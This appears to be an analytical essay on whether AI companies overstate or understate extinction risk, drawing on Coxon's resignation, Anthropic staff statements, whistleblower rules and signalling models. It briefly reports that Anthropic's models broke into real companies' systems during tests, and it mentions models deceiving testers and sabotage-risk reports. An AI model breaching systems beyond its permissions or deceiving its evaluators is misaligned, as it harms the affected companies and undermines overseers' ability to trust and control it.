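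The signatures show that many serious scientists were willing to endorse the sentence, but not what share of the field agreed with it. *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023) describes an email that Tegmark sent in late May to Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". An invitation like that appeals most to people who already admire those three, and the organisers did not publish how many people declined.

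### Belief, accuracy and bias

People arguing about the statement often conflate the claims that the speaker believes the warning, that the warning is accurate, and that the speaker's interests did not shape it. Each can be true when the others are false. A roofer who hasn't inspected a roof may lie about rot to get work, and the roof may be rotten anyway. Another may inspect it carefully and believe what he says, but be wrong because thirty years of paid repairs have taught him to see rot where there is none.

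Huang confuses the first two claims when he infers that the speakers must have hidden motives because their warnings make no sense to him. People often sincerely believe things that make no sense to others. Ng avoids this mistake in *Existential Risk?*, his reply to the statement, where he says that he respects some of the scientists who signed it, although he does not see how AI could cause extinction. The opposite mistake is to treat Coxon's assurance that AI developers are sincere as evidence that they are right.

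Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have argued for years that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, want to set motives aside. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a supplement to their 2025 book, they argue that executives' schemes have no bearing on how very intelligent machines would behave, and that the only way to find out whether the danger is real is to study the technology. They can hardly be accused of promoting the companies, since they told Altman and Musk that starting OpenAI seemed foolish and advised Amodei against his push to build ever larger models.

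Their logic is right, but motives still matter to most readers. Few people can judge the technical arguments for themselves, and much of the evidence about the newest models is inside the companies. Someone who has to rely on a company's account of its own tests needs to know how far to trust the company.

Even a completely honest speaker can be biased. In motivated reasoning, people demand less evidence for conclusions that suit them than for conclusions that don't, usually without noticing. It suits AI researchers to believe that their work is momentous, because momentous work is more exciting and makes their shares more valuable. It also suits them to believe that they can manage the danger, or that someone worse would build the technology if they stopped. The first belief would lead them to overstate what AI can do, and the second to understate the risk of building it. Motivated reasoning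 could therefore lead someone to think both that AI might end the world and that their own company should build it.

Aguirre told the Canadian committee that the heads of two AI companies had recently said in Davos that they would like to slow down but felt unable to because others would not. This bears on the challenge from Lazar and his co-authors. A frightened person could reason this way, so continuing to build does not prove that the fear is fake. But the same reasoning lets that person keep a very well-paid job, which is a reason to examine it closely. Krueger thinks the reasoning is mistaken because governments could stop the race by restricting the supply of specialised chips.

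People can also find fear rewarding in itself. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop that "ghost stories are contagious" and that being afraid is exciting. A critical report on OpenAI, quoted in the forum post *Moderate apocalypses*, grants that many people there clearly believe in the risks, but argues that the risks "serve marketing purposes regardless". A company can promote and publicise the employees whose honest opinions help it sell, without needing anyone to lie.

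### Who joins and who stays away

A company can be biased even if money has never swayed any employee, because people choose where to work. Suppose 300 researchers study the same evidence. A hundred conclude that AI is an ordinary technology, a hundred that it is momentous but manageable, and a hundred that it is momentous and unmanageable. If only the second group wants to work for a frontier developer, everyone there will sincerely hold a view that two thirds of the researchers reject. They will take their agreement as confirmation that they are right, even though it only reflects who applied.

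Real companies are less uniform, but the pattern is recognisable. Yudkowsky and Soares never joined one, and Coxon left. A colleague who stayed replied to him that the danger was above 10 percent within a decade and that there was no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, but that Anthropic was "trying its best". That is a greater danger than "manageable" usually suggests. People who stay are likely to expect more from AI than researchers who found it dull, and to fear it less than those who refused to help build it. Selection alone could therefore make a company overstate what its technology will do and understate how badly things could go.

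The critics are self-selected too. Someone who sees AI as an ordinary product with ordinary defects is more likely to study biased software than extinction, and journalists who want a sceptic will call that person. Worried outsiders are self-selected as well. Krueger, for example, founded a nonprofit that wants an indefinite moratorium on AI development, which someone with no fear of AI would not do. If he is right about the old taboo, academia also once looked less concerned than it was, because worried researchers kept quiet. Anyone who discounts Anthropic's staff because of selection should discount its critics for the same reason.

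The views people reach long after choosing their career are more informative. Hinton and Bengio spent decades developing neural networks before they began warning the public about them, so fear of extinction did not draw them into the field, and their conclusion reflects badly on their life's work. But Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them for that work and led AI research at Meta, did not sign the statement and still dismisses such fears. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio calls LeCun a friend and says they have debated the matter many times. They still disagree, and three people are too few for a two-to-one majority to mean much.

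## The case that companies understate the danger

Investors, regulators and recruits all give an AI company reasons to sound worried but not helpless, so its most profitable position is that the danger is serious and the company has it under control. On this view, the company's warnings are sincere but understated, and its official documents describe the danger as less severe than staff do among themselves.

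A company can understate the danger without anyone ordering a cover-up. Researchers, managers, lawyers and press officers all read a risk report before the public does. Any of them can soften a sentence for a respectable reason, such as thin evidence or the chance that a journalist will quote it out of context, and few have a reason to make it harsher. Executives also don't want to sound unhinged, as they would if they told a television interviewer that their product may kill everyone.

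Outsiders rarely see companies' drafts, so understatement is hard to check, but Anthropic has publicly corrected itself at least twice. It reworded a sentence in its risk report for Claude Mythos Preview that seemed to promise a way to fix misalignment in general, explaining that it had meant only the failures already found in that model. And after its models broke into real companies' systems during tests, Anthropic first said that the models appeared to believe they were still in a simulation. On September 9, 2026, it conceded that it "should have avoided making such strong claims", as Gonzales (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Both original statements erred on the reassuring side, though two corrections prove little.

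### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they believed no competitor would be as careful. Coxon said this gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (The Washington Times, 2026).

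According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", and that he heard the same people express fear in private. This is firsthand testimony of understatement, but he named nobody and gave no examples, so readers cannot compare the private remarks with the public ones.

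Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic and led alignment science there, replied within a day that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and he put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to get one.

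Samuel Marks, who led another safety team at Anthropic, agreed in his own thread, which he posted in a personal capacity. He wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Joe Benton, a third safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

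Anthropic did not immediately respond to reporters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). A spokesperson later told City AM (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*) that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been transparent about AI's benefits and risks. The spokesperson pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its safety framework, and said the world would benefit from a lawful, verifiable way for companies to pace their releases together. In the remarks City AM quoted, the spokesperson neither disputed nor endorsed Hubinger's figure and did not say whether Anthropic had a plan for superintelligence. This response is very close to the "serious, but in hand" position that the theory predicts.

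Coxon's accusations were narrower than the headlines suggested. He told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that it would have to, because a company under pressure to race will "skip steps in the oversight process". In a WIRED interview that Gonzales summarises, he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" of the two. The Next Web, in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also stressed that he described the safety work as inadequate to the pressure on it, but never as fake. His evidence concerns tone and where he thought the race was heading, and he revealed no suppressed test results or altered reports.

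### Low risk now, high risk later

Many headlines left out that Hubinger thought the risk from current models was low, citing Anthropic's own risk report, and that he saw the danger in recursive self-improvement. A year earlier, he had internally reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

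The two judgements are compatible because Bowman and colleagues assessed the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025, while Hubinger was talking about systems nobody has built. A doctor can truthfully tell a smoker that his lungs look clear today and that he will probably fall ill if he keeps smoking. But if the doctor mentions only the clear scan, the patient will misjudge his risk.

The most convincing part of the case for understatement is that a company's official assessments can omit its staff's worst fears without saying anything false. System cards and risk reports mostly assess existing models, while those fears concern future ones. Someone who read only the official assessments would learn that the risk was very low, and might never find out that the head of alignment science expected a greater than one-in-ten chance of extinction. A company could provide much of this missing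 information by publishing an anonymous survey of its staff, including how many declined to answer.

The claim that leaders hide their fear is weaker, since several have been open about it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) recalls that Dario Amodei had already given a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". His figure is still alarming, but it also covered misuse and severe job losses, so it is not directly comparable with Hubinger's. Days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that nobody was prepared for the consequences of a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. Hubinger mainly added the blunt admission that there was no plan.

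His estimate was also less unusual than it sounded. Nolan compares it with a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger was still a good deal more worried than the typical researcher, because his estimate covered only ten years and the survey questions set no deadline. His figure is an informed guess, since nobody can measure the probability of an event like this.

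Warnings can also understate a company's own responsibility. Cal Newport, the computer scientist who had proposed discounting AI companies' claims about Mythos, replied to the September posts in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He does not think that agents built on language models can become superintelligent, but he thinks one narrow type is dangerous: agents with hacking tools and few safeguards that run for days without supervision. Saying that "AI" might kill everyone makes the danger sound like a natural event, when particular companies are choosing to build particular systems. Newport thinks they could stop building these agents at almost no cost to their projected revenue. That seems optimistic, because customers pay for agents that can work alone for a long time, but he is right that a general warning leaves out who is making the decisions.

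### How pay and contracts keep staff quiet

AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares or similar equity, which vests, or becomes theirs, once they have worked there long enough. Suppose a researcher has $2 million in vested shares and will receive another $3 million if she stays. If she publishes a criticism that lowers the share price by 1 percent, her vested and unvested shares together lose $50,000 in value. If the company fires her for it, she loses the unvested $3 million. Her main financial reason to keep quiet is therefore the unvested shares. That reason disappears when she leaves, which may be one reason so much criticism appears in resignation letters.

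Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's equity vests only after six months and that he had left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still held equity in OpenAI, which gave him a reason to go easy on that company, but he was harder on it than on Anthropic.

For years OpenAI used exit agreements to keep former employees quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that anyone who refused or broke the promise could lose vested equity. The agreement also barred signers from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. The New York Times reported that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

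Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. Piper then published company documents, bearing his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely. Even if OpenAI never used that power, the threat could have kept people quiet, and those people would not have come forward to say so. Within days OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them.

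Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024 one of its co-founders, Sam McCandlish, said the company would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

On June 4, 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the open letter that complained of companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all withheld their names. The letter asked AI companies to commit to four things:

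- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
- They would let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

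The signatories said ordinary whistleblower law was not enough, because it mostly protects people who report crimes, and much of what worried them was legal.

California's SB 53 has since granted part of this. Developers cannot use a contract to get around its whistleblower protections, and large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protections would have done little for Coxon, who trained models and didn't manage safety risks, or for Hubinger, who wrote on a public website. It would also be hard to present "we have no plan for superintelligence" as the specific danger the act requires.

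EU law goes further in one respect, since its whistleblower directive can protect people who go public after the authorities fail to act. The directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it does not cover a frightening project that breaks no rule. In the US, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. An Anthropic employee who thought the company had misled shareholders about a danger could now try to rely on this protection.

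### The MisAnthropic Statement

The Center for AI Safety organised the extinction statement that Amodei signed in 2023. In November 2026, a day before shares in his company, Anthropic, were due to start trading, the center published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (Constantin, 2026) lists three charges from the center's announcement: that Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that it weakened its safety framework in February by dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

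The wording that people signed differs slightly on the last point and accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". A company could do both, on different bills. But someone who wants strict rules and someone who wants hardly any could each read that phrase as their own complaint, and the coalition includes people of both kinds. Nate Soares, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Other signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which distributes open models. Several signatories run their own AI companies. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

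So the signatures are good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but they do little to show that the danger is greater than Anthropic admits, since some signers think it is much smaller. The accusation that Anthropic uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public does bear on understatement. A buyer who hears that a company is the safe one may conclude that its products are safe, which is more than Hubinger would promise about future models.

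Anthropic had responded to that accusation in September, when it told City AM that it had always been open about "unprecedented risks". It can also cite its overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 safety index, which Gonzales notes was the highest of any company. That grade was a C+, and for existential safety Anthropic got a D+, the same as OpenAI. Coxon seems to have thought that Anthropic could be more careful than its competitors and still not be safe, and that may well be right.

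### Whether the critics are representative

Thousands of people have worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the public mostly hears from the few who leave in protest. A researcher who thinks the company describes its risks accurately has no reason to write a resignation thread about it. Protest also brings attention. Coxon's post got more than 100 million views on X, and he gave interviews to several news outlets that week. He could not have counted on this, though. Lichtenberg points out that Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about one million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to public anger over data centres and partly to an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. False claims can spread this way too, so the size of Coxon's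 audience is no reason to believe him more than Sharma.

Self-selection is less of a problem for the July 2026 letter, in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and the signatories kept their jobs. But an employee could want a slower pace without thinking that their employer's risk report is too mild.

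The best reply to the charge of suppression is that Anthropic's staff said all this in public. Hubinger posted under his own name weeks before a share offering that could value his employer at $2 trillion. Axios found that many people took his post for either a terrible gaffe or deliberate fear marketing. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argues against the marketing theory because no bank selling the shares would want such a headline, and companies pay to keep such messages out of the news. That seems right, and it also counts against the suppression theory, because Anthropic evidently had not frightened its senior safety staff into silence.

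But they published opinions about the future. No one in September released a withheld test result or an early draft of a risk report, and confidentiality agreements would have made that far riskier than publishing a forecast. Anthropic evidently tolerates employees who predict catastrophe, but that doesn't show whether it would tolerate one who wrote that a particular system card had left out a bad result. METR's October 2026 review, which drew on material the public has not seen, is more relevant to that question than anything Coxon or Hubinger posted.

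## What a warning reveals when the speaker has a stake

Outsiders rarely see a company's withheld test results or hear its researchers' private fears, so they have to decide how far to believe a speaker who gains from being believed. Ignoring a speaker because of a conflict of interest wastes information, because even a biased speaker may be more likely to warn about a real danger than an imaginary one. The likelihood ratio measures this difference. It is the probability that the speaker would issue the warning if the danger were real, divided by the probability that they would issue it if the danger were not real. A listener can multiply the odds they gave the danger before the warning by this ratio to get the odds they should give it afterwards.

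If a reader thinks a danger has a 10 percent chance of being real, then 100 of 1,000 such dangers would be real. A company that warns about 90 percent of real dangers and 60 percent of unreal ones would issue 90 true warnings and 540 false alarms. Only 90 of its 630 warnings would be true, so a warning should raise the reader's estimate from 10 percent to 14 percent (a likelihood ratio of 1.5). A more selective company, which warns about 70 percent of real dangers and 10 percent of unreal ones, would issue 70 true warnings and 90 false alarms, so its warning should raise the estimate to 44 percent (a likelihood ratio of 7).

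The choosier company misses more real dangers, but its warnings deserve much more weight. The first company's silence is slightly stronger evidence that a danger isn't real, since only 10 of the 370 possible dangers it doesn't warn about are real (under 3 percent), compared with 30 of the choosier company's 840 (nearly 4 percent).

A warning is evidence of danger if the speaker is more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. An ulterior motive weakens that evidence, but eliminates it only if the speaker would warn just as often without the danger. Cal Newport proposes discounting AI companies' claims almost entirely. Showing that fear sells doesn't justify this unless the companies would also be almost as willing to promote a fear they know to be false.

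Warnings from several companies may add little to a warning from one. If three companies with a ratio of 1.5 reached their warnings separately, the reader should multiply the ratios to get 27 percent. If all three warned because investors like to hear it, the second and third warnings add almost nothing, and the reader should stay near 14 percent.

Nobody can measure these percentages for superhuman AI, and it is easy to pick ones that justify what you already thought. But a sceptic can use the ratio as a guide and look for dangers that a company could have profited from exaggerating but called small. Economists have also studied what could keep the ratio above 1 when a speaker has reason to mislead, and their answer depends on whether listeners can check the statement and on what the speaker gives up by making it.

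### Cheap talk

An executive's essay about superhuman AI is close to pure cheap talk, a statement that takes no sacrifice to make and that nobody can check. Such talk can still inform people if the speaker's interests partly match theirs. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a biased speaker can credibly say which broad range a figure falls in, but not the exact figure.

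Suppose a company knows the level of some danger, on a scale from 0 to 1. The public wants to know it too, and initially considers every level equally likely. The company wants the public to believe the danger is 0.1 higher than it is, and its loss grows with the square of the gap between the public's belief and that target. Both sides know about this bias. If the public took the company's figures at face value, a company that saw a danger of 0.5 would say 0.6. The public would learn to subtract 0.1, the company would start saying 0.7, and the exaggeration would continue until the figures were uninformative.

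Now suppose the company can say only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.3. People who hear "low" believe the danger is 0.15, the middle of that range, and people who hear "high" believe it is 0.65. A company that sees a danger of exactly 0.3 wants people to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it doesn't care which word it uses. Below the line it prefers "low", because "high" would alarm people more than it wants, and above the line it prefers "high", so it never gains by lying.

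The scale has no room for a third word. Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4* of an MIT economics course that each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, a difference of 0.4 here. Two ranges fit, with widths of 0.3 and 0.7, but three would need more than 1.2 in total, and the scale is only 1 long. If the bias were 0.25 or more, even two would not fit, and the public should ignore the company.

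If a company wants to raise alarm, its reassurances are therefore more precise than its warnings. A reassurance narrows the danger to a range 0.3 wide, while a warning leaves a range 0.7 wide. The reverse is true of a company that wants the public to believe in 0.1 less danger than there is. The line between "low" and "high" moves to 0.7, so "low" means 0 to 0.7 and "high" means 0.7 or more. People should then estimate the danger at 0.35 when the company says "low" and 0.85 when it says "high".

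AI companies are probably biased toward both overstating what their models can do and understating how poorly they control them. So a company is more believable when it says its model is not much good at hacking, or that its model deceived the people testing it, than when it says the reverse. Wolitzky similarly argues that a speaker biased toward overstating something can credibly "confess" that its true level is the lowest possible.

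All this assumes that listeners know which way the speaker is biased. In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, an expert recommended one of two options to a decision maker who could also refuse both. When decision makers knew that the expert was biased towards one option, they discounted a recommendation for it, but only partially, roughly as the theory predicts. People reading AI companies' statements have a harder task because they disagree about what the companies' bias is.

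In theory, listeners learn nothing from a speaker who always wants more alarm, however much there already is, because such a speaker would pick the most frightening message every time. But the speaker's comparisons can still be credible. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) describes models in which a speaker can truthfully say which of two quantities is larger but cannot credibly state the size of either. A company that profits from fear in general might therefore be honest when it says it worries more about cyberattacks than about bioweapons. If it also sells cybersecurity, that comparison is less credible, like a salesperson's recommendation of the product that pays a higher commission.

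### Actions that cost something

A costly signal is an action that would not be worth taking for someone who did not believe what it conveys. The standard example, which Sobel attributes to the economist Michael Spence, is a degree. Even if a degree taught nothing useful, it could persuade an employer that a worker was capable, because capable workers find degrees easier to get. A costly signal is informative only if sending it is less worthwhile for the people the listener wants to screen out.

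Suppose delaying a model costs a company $100 million in sales but brings publicity worth $30 million. If the company expects an immediate release to cost it $80 million in lawsuits and lost trust, it gains $10 million by waiting. If it expects only $5 million of such harm, it would lose $65 million by waiting, so it releases the model. A delay therefore shows that the company is worried. If the publicity were worth $120 million, the company would delay in either case, and outsiders couldn't tell from the delay whether it was worried. Critics who call a delayed release a marketing stunt are in effect claiming that the publicity was worth more than the lost sales.

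CSET distinguishes "tying hands", in which a speaker makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing or expensive to break, from "sunk costs", which the speaker incurs at the start. California's fines for breaking a published safety framework are too small to constrain a large company much. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries, adds "foreclosure guarantees", actions that make a promise difficult or impossible to break later. An AI company could do something similar by giving an outsider a veto over its releases.

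Bueno de Mesquita, a researcher quoted in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, says firms may support common rules because those rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. That could be reason enough to ask for regulation despite the apparent expense of complying with it. A company could want that relief without being especially public-spirited, but it would have to place some value on safety. This explanation is therefore more favorable to the companies than the charge of regulatory capture.

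Even a credible signal shows only what the company believes, since a frightened company may give up a great deal to prevent something that was never going to happen.

### Evidence that listeners can check

A verifiable disclosure is a statement with evidence the listener can check, such as a working attack on a piece of software. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that when sellers can prove the quality of their products for free, even those with something to hide may reveal it. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) calls this "unraveling".

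Suppose five developers have models with danger levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each knows and can prove its own level, and customers want the safest model. If customers assume that a silent developer has an average model, at 3, the developers at 1 and 2 will publish their results. The average among the silent developers then rises to 4, so the developer at 3 publishes too, followed by the one at 4. Only the developer at 5 has no reason to publish, so customers can infer its level from its silence.

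In practice the process often stalls, partly because safety is much harder to prove than danger. *Cheap Talk*, a set of slides by Sobel (2007), gives the example of a pianist, who can prove by playing that she has at least a certain level of skill, but can't prove that she has no more, because she might be holding back. Similarly, completing a dangerous task proves that a model can do it, but failing proves much less, since a cleverer prompt might have worked. Sobel shows that speakers who want to seem high on some scale end up revealing everything if they can prove they are no lower than they claim, while the ability to prove they are no higher does not help. A company that wants to seem powerful can therefore supply proof, and customers can reasonably suspect one that doesn't. Silence is less suspicious from a company that wants to seem safe, because it may have no proof to offer.

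Silence is also weaker evidence of danger when outsiders do not know whether a company ran the test. Suppose that half of all models are dangerous, and that companies publish every clean result and hide every bad one. If nine in ten companies run the test, 91 percent of the silent ones have a dangerous model. If only one in ten runs it, the figure is 53 percent, close to the 50 percent for all models. A company can therefore protect itself by not testing. Forcing companies to publish their findings can give them more reason to avoid testing. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose the results. A disclosure law therefore needs to specify some of the tests that companies must run, as well as require them to publish the results.

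A whole industry can also benefit from silence. Dranove and Jin note that no cigarette manufacturer wanted to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others, because the news would have reduced demand for all cigarettes. An AI company with unusually obedient models could be in the same position. If it proved that its competitors' models disobey more often, it would also remind customers that models disobey.

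Unraveling also depends on listeners being suspicious of silence, and people are often too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The public seldom finds out what an AI company left unsaid, so it gets little feedback of this kind.

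*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only 4 of 13 AI companies both evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. Companies published more about capabilities, which help to sell a model, than about risks, which could invite lawsuits. Some of the other nine may not have tested, and some may have expected customers not to ask, so the finding doesn't show that these companies had the most dangerous models.

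Selective disclosure is still better than none. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, had people choose among ten AI systems for help with tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. Participants who saw each system's accuracy score, but not the quality of its data, avoided bad systems much better than those who saw neither. The scores helped less when bad systems were common. However, the experimenters chose which score to show, and a company would probably have chosen the one that made its product look best.

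### When a warning helps a rival

A company may also keep a real danger secret because its competitors would hear the warning too. Ding (2026) models this problem in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, a paper prompted by Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. A warning lets defenders fix a problem, but it also hints to competitors that the company has made progress.

The model has two laboratories. The first, the sender, privately learns whether its tests have produced checkable evidence of a hazard. It also knows whether it has reached an advanced stage at which its rival could still catch up, and what it would cost to prepare a report. The sender can warn only if it has the evidence, but it can always stay silent. A warning proves that the hazard is real but is not direct evidence of progress. Defenders respond with a protective measure, such as patching vulnerable software.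 The rival sees whether the sender warned, then either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates its research.

The sender gains *b* from warning, minus the cost of the report, which is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and *C*. *b* includes the sender's own benefit from a lower risk of accident, plus any subsidy or good publicity. If the rival accelerates, an advanced sender loses *K_H* and any other sender loses a smaller amount, *K_L*, because an advanced laboratory has a lead to lose. The rival gains more by accelerating when the sender is advanced, but a proven hazard makes rushing riskier for both. It accelerates only if it thinks the chance that the sender is advanced is at least *u*. For instance, if catching up were worth 10 against an advanced sender and nothing against any other, and the expense and danger of rushing together amounted to 4, *u* would be 0.4.

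The last ingredient is *q*, the share of laboratories with evidence of a hazard that are advanced. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a finding is news about progress. Ding's Theorem 1 says that if *q* is no greater than *u*, the rival never accelerates after a warning. If *q* is greater, it accelerates with probability *x*:

*x* = *b* / *b†*, up to a maximum of 1, where *b†* = *K_H* + (1 − *q*) *u* (*K_H* − *K_L*) / (*q* − *u*)

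Suppose *q* = 0.6, *u* = 0.4, *K_H* = 4, *K_L* = 2 and *C* = 10. Then *b†* = 4 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 2) / 0.2 = 5.6. If the reward is 2.8, the rival accelerates after half of all warnings.

The rival responds to a warning by accelerating half the time, because neither extreme would last. If the rival never accelerated, both kinds of laboratory would report 28 percent of real hazards. A warning would then come from an advanced laboratory 60 percent of the time, which would make accelerating worthwhile. If the rival always accelerated, an advanced laboratory would lose 4 by warning and gain at most 2.8, so it would never warn. Every warning would then come from a laboratory that was not advanced, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate. When the rival accelerates half the time, advanced laboratories report 8 percent of real hazards and the others report 18 percent. The chance that a warning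 comes from an advanced laboratory is then 40 percent, and at that level the rival gains nothing by changing its behaviour.

The table shows what happens as the reward increases. The last row uses the figures from Ding's numerical example, in which defenders who receive a warning cut the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and a rival's acceleration raises it by 4.

| | *b* = 2.8 | *b* = 4.2 | *b* = 5.6 |
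|---|---|---|---|
| Real hazards that advanced laboratories report | 8% | 12% | 16% |
| Real hazards that other laboratories report | 18% | 27% | 36% |
| Real hazards reported overall | 12% | 18% | 24% |
| Rival's belief that a sender who warns is advanced | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that the rival accelerates after a warning | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Change in accident risk per real hazard, in percentage points | −0.12 | 0 | +0.24 |

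Raising the reward from 2.8 to 4.2 produces 50 percent more warnings, all of them true. But the rival also accelerates more often after each warning, so the share of real hazards that lead to acceleration rises from 6 percent to 13.5 percent. The rival's belief stays at 40 percent because its extra acceleration deters just enough advanced laboratories from warning to cancel the effect of the higher reward. An official who read only the published warnings would see that they were as accurate as before and came from the same mix of laboratories, and could easily miss that the race had sped up.

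At a reward of 4.2, the extra acceleration adds exactly as much risk as the defenders remove. With these numbers, accident risk is lowest at a reward of 2.1, when laboratories report only 9 percent of real hazards, so paying them to report more would be a mistake.

Ding also finds that voluntary warnings always reduce the overall risk of an accident if a laboratory's only reason to warn is that it benefits from lower risk. The laboratory pays for the report and bears the harm from the rival's response, so it would warn only if the protection outweighed the danger from a faster race. Outside rewards, such as good publicity, remove this guarantee. If critics are right that frightening announcements attract customers, a company's completely accurate warning could still leave everyone less safe.

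In the model, adding a confidential channel works much better than relying on public warnings alone. A laboratory can tell defenders in secret for a reward of 3.8, slightly less than the 4.2 for a public warning, and some advanced laboratories switch to doing so. The rival then accelerates after only 10 percent of public warnings, down from 75 percent, and laboratories report 39 percent of real hazards through one channel or the other, up from 18 percent. This argument makes California's practice of keeping companies' summaries of internal risks out of public view look more defensible, but the state would have to get the details, without a leak, to people who could act on them.

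Forcing laboratories to publish every hazard would do worse than a modest reward. Advanced laboratories would have to publish too, so 60 percent of warnings would come from them, and the rival would always accelerate. With the accident figures above, each published hazard would add a percentage point of risk. This result assumes that acceleration adds more danger than defenders can remove. If defenders cut the risk by 5 points instead of 3, compulsory publication would make everyone safer.

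### How far the model fits real companies

The numbers in the worked example only illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for real laboratories. Several of Ding's assumptions are also doubtful.

In the model, a warning reveals progress only indirectly, but real announcements often include test scores, as Ding acknowledges Anthropic's did. Rivals also hear rumours. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics, within days of hearing that someone else had made a breakthrough. That is good evidence that news of progress can redirect a rival's research, but it also suggests that keeping quiet about a hazard may not keep the progress secret. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another model of the race, rivals learn about a company's internal capabilities after a delay, once it deploys them. A warning then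 only lets rivals find out sooner, and if releases are frequent, silence protects the company for a few months at most.

Ding also assumes that advanced laboratories lose more than others by warning and gain no more. They may well gain more, because a frightening demonstration is a better advertisement for a company with a powerful product to sell. If that advantage were large enough, advanced laboratories would warn more often than others, and a rival would be right to treat a warning as strong evidence of a lead.

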